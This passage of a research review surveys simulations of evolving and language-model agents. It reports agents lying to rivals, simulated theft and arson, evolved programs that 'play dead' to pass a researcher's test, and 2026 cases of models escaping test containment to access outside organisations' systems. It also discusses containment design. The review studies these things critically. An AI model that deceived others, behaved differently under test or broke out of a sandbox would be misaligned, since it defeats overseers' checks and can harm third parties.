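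Agents can also create artifacts, which are named pieces of text that stay in the world. Any agent that enters an artifact's cell can read, edit, take or destroy it. Artifacts can outlast their authors, so agents can leave information for others born much later.

An agent reproduces by spending energy to create one child, which inherits a list of numbers for traits such as honesty, agreeableness, dominance and the drive to reproduce. Each number has a 50% chance of mutating by a random amount, usually less than 0.3 on a scale that for most traits runs from −1 to 1. The numbers affect an agent's behavior only through its prompt, so a child with a higher dominance score than its parent uses the same network but has a prompt that describes a more controlling character.

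### What kept the populations alive?

The researchers tested eight versions of this world, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps for each. These are the average results for six of them:

| Version | Duration in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, a view of one step, mild encouragement to explore | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No encouragement, only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
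| Prompt describes the agent as driven to create | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents can create artifacts but not see them | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents prompted to be creative wrote a lot, rarely looked for food and hardly reproduced. Their populations lasted little longer than a single lifespan. A few sentences in the prompt influenced these agents more than the threat of starvation did, even though the same prompt told them they would die without energy.

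Plentiful food did not help either. Of the two versions with a 20-step view, the one with more food did worse, and both did worse than the standard version. *TerraLingua* suggests that a longer history overloads the agents and makes their decisions less stable. This could explain why both did worse than the standard version, but not why more food made the result worse. Agents with plentiful food defended territory more, and their groups showed more aggression and dominance. The difference in duration is tentative because each version was run only five times.

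In every version, agents gave energy away, and such acts often outnumbered purely self-interested ones. Theft, killing and deception were rare. *TerraLingua* attributes this partly to the training that makes language models helpful. In one case, two agents stole energy from each other until one of them moved away. Another agent left a note falsely warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep the others away.

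Agents that shared artifacts cooperated more, but their populations did not survive longer. Agents that could not see artifacts were the least altruistic and the most aggressive, yet their populations lasted longest.

### Commands and resistance

Agents based new artifacts on earlier ones. In one run, early notes proposing collaboration led to a protocol for sharing energy and then to a master plan that also used other agents' maps of food. The longest chain of descent averaged 175 artifacts in the standard world. But most artifacts were repetitive, and only about 0.4% of those in the standard world scored as even moderately novel. Artifacts are only text, and some described powers they did not have, such as an "Energy Sharing Hub" that was supposed to transfer 10 units when activated.

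Late in one run, at step 2,603, an artifact called "command beacon" appeared with an order for all beings to report to a particular place and a threat against those who refused. A second artifact soon repeated the order and added another place. At step 2,664 a declaration of autonomy appeared, followed by several manifestos for freedom, one of which included the phrase "mandates are outdated". At step 2,790 a new artifact restored the command, with a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission.

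The conflict lasted longer than any agent could live. The last order appeared 187 steps after the first, and the agent that wrote it was born in between. Later agents may have learned of the dispute from texts that earlier agents left behind, though a model whose prompt gives it a high dominance score might also write such orders without having read any. The texts show that agents claimed authority and rejected it, but not that anyone obeyed or carried out the threats.

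### What did selection contribute?

Selection among the agents probably explains little of the culture, because agents can build on what others have written without it. In one version, the researchers removed the personality traits, which left no inherited differences for selection to act on. The artifacts were still as complex as those in the standard world, with an average score of 0.68 in both.

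Selection also had little time to work. A run of 3,000 steps covers only 30 full lifespans, although agents can reproduce well before they die. *TerraLingua* mainly reports duration, behaviour and artifacts, not which traits spread. A control like Channon's shadow population could isolate the effect of selection by giving each newborn the traits of a randomly chosen living agent instead of its parent's. If personalities changed in the same way under this control, selection would not be the cause.

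### Passing strategies to the next generation

Other researchers leave out food and births and let strategies compete. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents play the Donor Game, in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the giver gives up, and agents can learn how a recipient has treated others. The highest earners survived each generation, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. According to Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cooperative model, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

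Zúñiga Bolívar used Willis and colleagues' method to test four newer models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which a model from the same provider then turned into Python code. The prompt assigned these attitudes, so the experiment measures how well each one fares, not which one a model would choose.

The simulation then applied selection to a population of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, an agent drew a strategy at random from those its model had written for that attitude. The simulation repeatedly replaced one agent with a copy of another, favouring high scorers for copying, until all 12 had the same attitude. This procedure, called a Moran process, could change how common each attitude was but could not produce new strategies.

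Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each setting. When the three attitudes started equal, aggression took over in at most 27% of runs, and cooperation was the most common winner for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. A harder test started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones. If attitude made no difference, aggression would take over in 67% of those runs. It did so in these shares:

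| Model | Direct prompt | Game disguised as a real-world situation | Strategy revised after self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

When every move also had a 10% chance of flipping, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of these runs. The highest figure, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only ten points above the 67% expected by chance.

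The table gives reason to doubt Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that the provider predicts the outcome better than anything else. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the prompt moved the result by 47 points, more than the gap between any two models given the same prompt. The two Google models also differed considerably from each other.

Cooperation did so well partly because the matches were long. In a match of ten rounds, tit for tat can spread among constant defectors once it makes up more than one in 17 of the population. These matches had 1,000 rounds, which lowers the threshold to about one in 2,000. Almost any strategy that cooperates and retaliates should therefore succeed from the starting positions in this study. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 1.08 points per round against its cooperative ones, which earned 3 points with each other. Cooperation's success shows that the models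 can write good reciprocal strategies, but it is weaker evidence that they are inclined to cooperate.

The study never put strategies from different providers together, so its results can't be used to predict what would happen in a mixed population. A later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different kind of selection, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or selection method explains the disagreement.

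### Programs that read each other's code

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. This can make cooperation stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. For example, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and each player gets 3 points. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1 point, because the other program then defects too. Neither player gains by changing programs, so the pair is called a program equilibrium.

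Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct about 84% of the time even after the researchers had replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

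Next, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs with three objectives. Some aimed only to maximise their own payoff. Others had the same aim but were told to avoid deception and exploitation, and a third group was told to deceive where it helped. Each pair of agents played ten games. After each game, the agents saw each other's previous code and could rewrite their own programs. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing.

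The agents played either a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. When one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses two points. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game. All three types of agent tended to earn most when paired with cooperative agents, but the other two types exploited them only moderately.

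Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over whatever the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative agents, which were instructed to be fair, or the deceptive agents, which were instructed to deceive, could take over, depending on their initial shares.

This last step was a calculation, with no further contests between agents. It assumes that each type's average payoff against every other type stays the same as the population changes, but real agents might rewrite their programs in response. All three types use the same model, so the trait that spreads in the calculation is an objective that a person wrote.

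The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards, so cooperation did not depend mainly on reading code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many came to resemble tit for tat.

### Paying for every word

Agents in the Energy Society do not reproduce, but thinking costs them energy. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five small language models in a group for 30 rounds. Each time a model generates text, it pays

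cost = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and S is the size of the model, roughly in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a model of size 4 about 30 units and a model of size 9 about 45.

The agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward. In each round, the agents recommend actions to one another, then each privately chooses to attempt a question, donate energy or do nothing. An agent with no energy shuts down, but a donation can restart it.

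Hansen and colleagues compared two versions of one line in the prompt. It told each agent to maximise either its own energy or the total energy of the group. These are averages over five runs:

| Model | Active rounds, individual goal | Active rounds, collective goal | Share of actions spent donating, collective goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
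| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

No model donated energy under the individual goal, but under the collective goal the smaller models gave energy to the two larger ones, and some of these donors shut down as a result.

The agents donated generously to help the group, but they didn't work out whether their donations increased its energy. Even with the individual goal, the two larger models had earned back only 0.55 and 0.38 units for each unit they used, so restarting them was likely to waste the group's energy. Each donation also took up a round in which the donor could have earned energy. In total, the five agents were active for about 112 rounds with the collective goal and 109 with the individual one, a gain of less than 3%.

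When the researchers removed the penalty for size, no agent shut down or donated under either goal, so the earlier donations were meant to save others from shutting down, not to share wealth evenly. The agents also used their discussions to avoid attempting the same question. Without discussion, these collisions rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run under the individual goal and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the collective goal.

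Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn anything from it. Only one model did so, four times in total and only with the individual goal. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the agent's action for the round and hurting a rival did not raise the saboteur's own energy. A fairer test would let agents gain energy from sabotage.

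Agents used advice in ways that could benefit themselves. When given the individual goal, they more often recommended one question to several others while choosing something else themselves. Agents who followed the advice would have had to split the reward.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much richer simulation, built by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations and have more than 120 tools for talking, voting, doing research and publishing. Their energy falls constantly, and they must earn credits to restore it. They can also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings, although the rules forbid all three.

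The company ran five worlds for 15 days each. One model controlled all the agents in four of them, and the fifth had a mixture. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the announcement of the study, gives these crime counts for one representative run of each:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
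| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

Akkil and colleagues say their study is not a ranking of models. They report one run per world, and they mostly chose cheaper models over each company's best. Angelo (2026), however, presented the study in *Fortune* as a safety ranking with Claude first.

Crime rates do not explain why agents survived in some worlds and died in others. The Grok and Gemini worlds both had about 46 crimes a day, but all the Grok agents died and all the Gemini agents lived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The crime counts are also uncertain. Akkil and colleagues give 237 explicit violations for the mixed world, not 352, and they give two different totals for one agent's arsons, 28 and 56.

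Agents could vote to create new agents, and those in the mixed world wrote a welcome letter for one, but no world gained any. Some agents died and others survived, but there was no next generation to inherit anything, so these worlds did not evolve.

Emergence AI's boldest claim is that a safe agent can learn unsafe behaviour from its neighbours. It says that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed world. The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade, among more than 4,000 actions. Kade threatened an agent that had burned its home twice, and stole from that agent twice. The other Claude agent in that world committed no violations. Retaliation explains this better than a gradual change in norms, since nobody had burned Kade's home in the all-Claude world.

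Grok agents committed violations less often in the mixed world than in their own, but this may not be because their neighbours restrained them. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. However, Grok controlled all ten characters in its own world and only three in the mixed world, and the characters had different instructions. The conflict mediator's instructions included using "physical confrontations" to create real stakes, and Gemini played that character in the mixed world. A fair comparison would look at the same characters in both worlds, over many runs.

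### Do the prompts and training explain the results?

The prompts in these worlds suggest behavior as well as describe the rules. In Emergence World, every agent has a need for influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, though it adds that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", so an agent that burns a building may be playing that part. In TerraLingua's standard world, the prompt says that agents may cooperate, compete or fight.

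Selection could not remove the effects of such a prompt. In Tierra, a program that spent its time on anything other than copying itself left fewer descendants. TerraLingua's agents can inherit different personalities, but they all receive the same general instructions. If those instructions lead them to neglect food, mutation cannot give their descendants better ones.

The effects of training are harder to separate from those of the world. Language models have read a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat, so they may repeat a familiar answer instead of working out a strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompt gives some evidence of this. When the prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation and did not mention game theory, aggression took over more often for all four models, from both starting mixes and with or without random mistakes. But the disguise may also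 have changed what the models took "aggressive" to mean. New games with unfamiliar payoffs would be a better test, particularly if the standard cooperative strategies failed in them.

Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs reduce the effect of chance on which attitude takes over, but they all reuse one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt, and a second set from the same model might give different results. *TerraLingua* and the Energy Society have only five runs per condition, so their large effects are more believable than their small ones.

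Some of the findings also depend on another language model's judgement. In *TerraLingua*, Claude models labelled the agents' behaviour, scored artifacts for novelty and traced the artifacts' ancestry. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used GPT-4o to decide which programs contained feints, and found them almost only among agents told to deceive. But GPT-4o's input also included each agent's description of its strategy, which may have revealed the intention to deceive.

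Akkil and colleagues checked how reliable such a judge was. A Gemini model flagged 81 actions as deception across their five worlds, and the researchers compared each with the simulator's records. They confirmed 39 as ordinary deception. Another 11 were part of experiments that the agents had openly declared, 14 were not deception, and the researchers could not settle the other 17 from the records. The judge had marked some true reports of theft and arson as fabricated. Of the 39 confirmed cases, 18 came from the Claude world, the one with no crimes, and nearly all of those were false claims to have run out of credits.

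## Do evolved agents learn to deceive?

The Claude agents in Emergence World that falsely claimed to have run out of credits were trained on text with many examples of people lying, so they are weak evidence of what competition produces on its own. Programs that evolve from random or very simple beginnings have no such examples to copy, yet some have evolved to mislead one another or to give misleading results in a researcher's tests.

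An agent can mislead others without intending to. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another kind of firefly, then eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out in *Deception* that these females clearly deceive the males but surely have no complex intentions or beliefs. Biologists call this functional deception. A behaviour is functionally deceptive if selection favoured it because it misleads another agent or a test. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) recommends a functional definition for AI because it avoids the need to establish what a system intends.

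This definition excludes mistakes, because misleading others is not what makes them spread. It also excludes much exploitation. Tierra's parasites ran their hosts' code without misleading them, and the hide-and-seek agents exploited errors in the simulated physics without concealing anything.

### Playing dead in Avida

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes the clearest case of programs misleading a test. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. The programs could do better by performing the logical operations that earned extra processor time, or by becoming harder for mutations to damage. He wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to block every mutation that made a program replicate faster.

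Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. Ofria expected replication rates to stop improving. They stayed level for a time, then began to rise.

This happened because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, a behavior Lehman and colleagues compare to "playing dead" in front of a predator. In the main world, where the inputs varied, the same programs replicated faster than their ancestors.

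The test itself created the pressure to do this, because it selected only against speed that showed up during testing, while Ofria had meant to select against speed in general. A mutant that stops replicating when given the test's numbers looks slower than its parent, so it passes. It loses very little in the main world if those numbers seldom come up there. The same mutation also hides later improvements, because descendants that evolve faster replication still stop during the test.

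He next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main world, so that programs could not recognize the test by particular numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. Programs now performed the rewarded operations only some of the time. A program that performed an operation half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it in the test, and could then benefit from it in the main world.

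A simplified calculation shows why acting at random can benefit a program. Suppose the program performs the operation with probability p, gains speed in proportion to p, and passes the test with probability 1 − p. Its expected gain is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. If it had to pass nine separate tests, the best p would be one tenth, and the expected gain would be about 15% of the gain with one test. More tests of this kind would reduce the benefit of acting at random but not remove it.

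Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, while programs were running, eliminated any that would have replicated faster than their ancestors. Programs could no longer gain by behaving differently in a test, because the system now measured the replication rate that gave them their advantage.

Other evolved programs have passed tests they should have failed without distinguishing the tests from normal use. In the same collection, a program-repair system "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. Anyone who used that program would soon notice the problem. The Avida programs, however, behaved differently in the test than in normal use, so repeating Ofria's original test would never have exposed them.

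The Avida story is an anecdote. It doesn't include the number of runs that evolved the trick, and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising. The story shows that selection can produce programs that recognise a test, but not how often this happens.

### Robots that hide food from one another

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied deception between agents more systematically in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with food and poison near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for every time step near the food and lost one for every time step near the poison. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted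 others risked losing its place. Each robot could also turn on a blue light, visible to the others, without losing points.

Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network. The best 200 of the 1,000 robots in each generation became parents, and their offspring went into groups at random, so group members were not close relatives. The researchers evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

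At first the robots flashed at random, but their lights soon revealed where the food was, because robots that found it stayed there and others evolved to approach blue light. The researchers measured how well the light predicted the direction of the food, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get that value if the food was in the brightest quarter of its view half the time, in each of the next two quarters a fifth of the time, and in the dimmest a tenth of the time.

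Selection then favoured robots that kept their lights off near food. The information carried by the light fell sharply until generation 46, and from generation 53 robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food.

However, 11.2% of the robots still lit up more than half the time when they were near the food. Mitri and colleagues explain that hiding the food became less useful as more robots did it. Once blue light was a poor guide to where the food was, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up beside the food attracted fewer rivals. Selection then became too weak to remove the mutations that made robots light up there. When the researchers cut the mutation rate a hundredfold for the second half of a run, robots lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%. The light was no less informative,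 though, because the robots had also become better at finding food and more of them gathered around it.

Whether hiding food in this way is deception depends on the definition. According to *Alignment of Language Agents*, the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki do not count withholding a signal as deception. An earlier experiment with very similar robots produced a clearer case. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), unrelated robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 populations the others still tended to approach blue light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

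The false signals probably worked because robots had evolved to approach the light when it still marked the crowd around the food. This attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if following the light no longer helped them find food.

### When does honesty evolve?

The same robots evolved honest signals when they shared genes or rewards. Floreano and colleagues tested groups of clones and groups of unrelated robots, selecting either the best individuals or the best groups. The lights improved performance in every combination except unrelated robots selected individually. Among clones selected as groups, 12 of 20 populations evolved to light up near food and approach blue light. The other eight lit up near poison, and seven of these evolved to avoid blue light.

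Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, evolved 30 populations at each of five levels of relatedness, from unrelated robots to clones. Signals became more reliable as relatedness rose, with a correlation of 0.58. Performance also rose, but not when the robots could not see blue light, so the improvement came from the signals. *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, an experiment with evolving bacteria, also found that chemical signalling broke down as relatedness fell.

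Nothing keeps agents honest when their interests are directly opposed. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) analyses a game in which a sender sees a coin toss and reports the result truthfully or falsely. The receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite, and the sender wins if the receiver is wrong. Otherwise the receiver wins. Lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe the reports, and belief declines while more than half of senders lie. The replicator equation therefore predicts that the shares of liars and believers will cycle endlessly. In finite populations without mutation, chance eventually leaves only one strategy in each role. The role with less at stake is more likely to win, because it evolves more slowly and can exploit whichever strategy the other role has already settled on.

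Even rivals can signal honestly if a liar loses more than it gains. Suppose a threat display makes an opponent retreat, which is worth 5 points, but a strong agent loses 2 points by displaying and a weak one loses 7. Only strong agents gain by displaying, so the display is a reliable sign of strength. In one version of the 2010 robot study, robots lost 0.04 points for each time step they were lit up, and relatedness affected reliability in much the same way. But robots lost these points wherever they lit up, so the experiment did not test whether a penalty for false signals would make unrelated robots honest.

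### Cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit

Reciprocity protects cooperators only if they can tell who has defected. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a population of conditional cooperators, open defectors and deceivers, who defect but pay a cost to hide it. In their main example, cooperating costs 0.5 and gives the partner 1.5, and conditional cooperators mistakenly help 20% of the defectors they should refuse. Suppose that hiding a defection costs 0.2. Cooperators earn 1 from each other, and the outcome depends on how often they miss the deception:

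| Chance that a cooperator misses the deception | What a rare deceiver earns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | Deceivers cannot spread |
| 80% | 1.06 | Deceivers replace cooperators, then open defectors replace deceivers |
| Almost 100% when deceivers are rare, falling as they spread | 1.30 | A stable mixture of about 68% cooperators and 32% deceivers |

In the second case, the deceivers eliminate the cooperators they exploit. Once none are left to fool, hiding a defection wastes resources. Deception lasts in this model only if it works less well as it becomes more common.

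McNally and Jackson also compared 24 species of primates and found more reports of deception in species that cooperate in more ways. They treat this only as initial support, because almost all the reports were anecdotes.

### Does social competition select for bigger brains?

If agents gain by spotting cheats and by cheating undetected, selection might favour increasingly capable agents. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested this with neural networks that could gain or lose neurons by mutation, up to a limit of 20. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and chose whether to cooperate. Some neurons could store information from earlier rounds. Fitness was the average payoff minus a penalty for every neuron, so extra neurons were favoured only if they raised the payoff by more than the penalty.

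Populations of 50 networks played either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the snowdrift game, in which cooperating with a defector is still better than mutual defection. The researchers ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations. Selection for larger networks was strongest while cooperation was rising from a low level. A network gains little from tracking its partner's behavior when almost all networks defect. Once almost all of them cooperate, unconditional cooperators do just as well with fewer neurons, but they allow defectors to spread again, and the cycle repeats.

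In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks also grew stronger as strategies resembling tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. McNally and colleagues call the process a Machiavellian arms race, in which complex strategies select for other complex strategies that can outwit them. Some networks became "false cooperators", which cooperated at first and then defected. Larger networks were associated with slightly less cooperation on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma and made almost no difference to cooperation in the snowdrift game.

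These results support the idea that social competition can favour more capable agents, but they are weak evidence that it favours cunning ones. Neuron count measures how complex a network's behaviour could be, not how deceptive it is. The researchers found false cooperators by inspecting individual networks, but did not show that deception drove the growth in neuron count. The agents could also only cooperate or defect, which left little room for elaborate schemes.

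Deception does not need a large network either, since 33 connections were enough for the robots. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on studying behaviour with artificial agents, therefore argues for comparing how complex deceptions are and how many contexts they work in. One scale is the psychologist Robert Mitchell's four levels of deception, which *Catch me if you can* applies to wild mice. From lowest to highest, the levels are a fixed disguise, an automatic response to a particular stimulus, a trick learned from its rewards, and a deliberate attempt to deceive. The Avida programs that stopped on certain numbers reached the second level.

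Evaluations since 2025 have found that large language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they recognise a test. But training, unlike evolution, adjusts one network's weights instead of selecting among mutating copies. A model may also recognise a test only because its training data described tests, even if recognising them never helped it pass one.

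## Could a simulation breed a dangerous agent, and would containment hold?

The Avida programs that played dead misled a researcher but endangered nobody. A simulated agent could harm people only if it were competent enough to do so, it had aims or habits that would be harmful outside the simulation, and its effects reached beyond the simulation.

Worlds of self-copying programs have not come close to producing general competence. Most stall, and rerunning the evolution of animal brains would take an enormous amount of computation. But an agent can cause trouble without general competence. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, recalls the Internet Worm, a fairly primitive self-copying program that a student released in November 1988. A worm that could evolve would be worse, because natural selection would favour the variants hardest to remove, just as it favours insects that survive DDT. Today's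 program worlds are very unlikely to breed an agent that can outwit people, but it is easier to imagine them breeding one that is hard to get rid of if the programs run directly on real computers.

Harmful habits evolve more readily than competence does. In any world where agents die, selection favours whatever postpones death or avoids removal, such as playing dead in Avida. Most such habits are useless outside the simulation, however. A Tierran parasite, for example, exploits a way of searching memory that ordinary computers do not have.

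### Ray's virtual computer

Thomas Ray originally meant to evolve programs in the memory of a real personal computer. According to Levy, he planned to isolate the machine, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. The programs could still have reached another computer through carelessness or sabotage. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos, suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one. The programs would then be in a language that worked only in the simulation.

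In 1991 Ray gave three reasons for evolving programs on a virtual computer instead of a real one. The most urgent was that evolution in real machine code might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Programs for a virtual computer are only data to the real one, so they are no more threatening than a text file. The second reason was that programs tied to one kind of hardware would become obsolete with it. The third was that real machine languages are so brittle that they might not support much evolution, in which case the danger would not arise.

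That third reason has since weakened. Cicala and colleagues evolved self-copying programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor. Digital Red Queen used a language model to evolve strong programs in Redcode, which Ray had considered a poor language for evolution. Researchers should therefore rely on the virtual computer for protection, not on the difficulty of evolving real code.

In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) wanted to spread Tierra across many computers on the internet and let its programs evolve freely. In *Containment*, Ray (1995) explained why he thought this was safe. A Tierran program could not send data over the network directly. If it executed an instruction to communicate, the simulation software, which did not evolve, would pass the data to another copy of Tierra. Ray also planned hard limits on how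 much each program could send. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

Ray compared Tierra to an email program. He argued that the people who write emails are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, but their messages cause no problems on the network because they are just data. Five years later, the ILOVEYOU worm spread by email to millions of computers because people opened the attachment and their computers ran it. Data is harmless only if nobody who receives it runs it or acts on it. Tierra met that condition because no real machine could execute Tierran code.

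A fault in the simulator could in principle let a program write outside its allotted memory, and evolving agents are good at finding faults. But to do more than that, the program would also need code that worked on the real machine. Nothing in the simulation would have selected for such code, so the program would probably crash the simulator.

*Digital Red Queen* similarly argues that Core War programs cannot run anywhere else because they are written in an artificial language for an artificial machine. This is as convincing as Ray's argument, but it covers only the programs, not other uses of the method. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same algorithm could discover real software exploits and defences, or design biological viruses and drugs. These products would be useful because they worked outside the simulation, and safety would depend on who received them.

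### When the agents are language models

Tierran programs had no knowledge of the outside world and no way to affect it. An agent based on a language model already has general competence from its training, so that competence does not have to evolve. The agent can also write English and ordinary computer code, which people and machines outside the simulation may act on.

Such an agent can still be well contained. In TerraLingua, an agent can only choose from a short list of actions that change the simulated grid, so even its threats are only text that other agents read. If the experimenter gives the same model a web browser or lets it run commands on a real computer, containment depends on whether the surrounding software is configured correctly.

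Several tests failed in this way in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models, while being tested for hacking ability, had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

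In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment. Claude's instructions in these tests described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic signed an agreement with the evaluation organisation METR for an independent investigation that would initially last eight weeks.

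The September assessment added a fourth case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic had missed it in its first search of 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. So even a company that had complete records and was looking for a known kind of failure overlooked a case at first.

These models were trained, not evolved in a population of competing agents, so the incidents are not evidence that simulations breed dangerous agents. They do show that a supposedly closed test can have effects outside it. Unlike a program in Tierra, a language model may act less carefully if it treats its environment as a simulation, and a leak could then do more harm.

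Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions. Xinhua reports that the institute tested seven models and recorded 19 actions that clearly exceeded the test's limits, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

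Experts disagreed about the breakouts. Andrew Soltan of Oxford University said that one happened only because the testers had turned the safeguards off, and that AI had not gone rogue on its own. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said the main point was that a company had failed to contain its own test and had harmed someone else. Both can be right, because testing dangerous abilities requires turning the safeguards off, and the test therefore needs stronger containment than normal use.

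### Agents that breed on public blockchains

Spore.fun ran on the open internet without containment. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched it in December 2024 as an experiment in letting AI agents earn money and reproduce. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild* by collecting 17,214 posts from the original agent, tracing its descendants' transactions and interviewing the developers.

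Each agent uses a language model and has its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. When created, it issues a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and starts promoting it. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can reproduce. If the coin does not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down. A child inherits its parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts. The agents run on secure hardware that prevents even the computer's owner from reading or altering them.

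The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 only the original was still running, and its coin was worth $1.1 million. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the lineage did not demonstrate open-ended evolution. With only 14 agents, there was little opportunity for selection.

Even so, these rules can create a harmful incentive without any malicious agent. Fitness was the amount speculators would pay for a coin, so a longer run would have favoured agents that attracted money, whether or not the buyers lost it. Hu and Rong ask whether the developers, the people who traded with the agents, or somebody else would be responsible for such losses.

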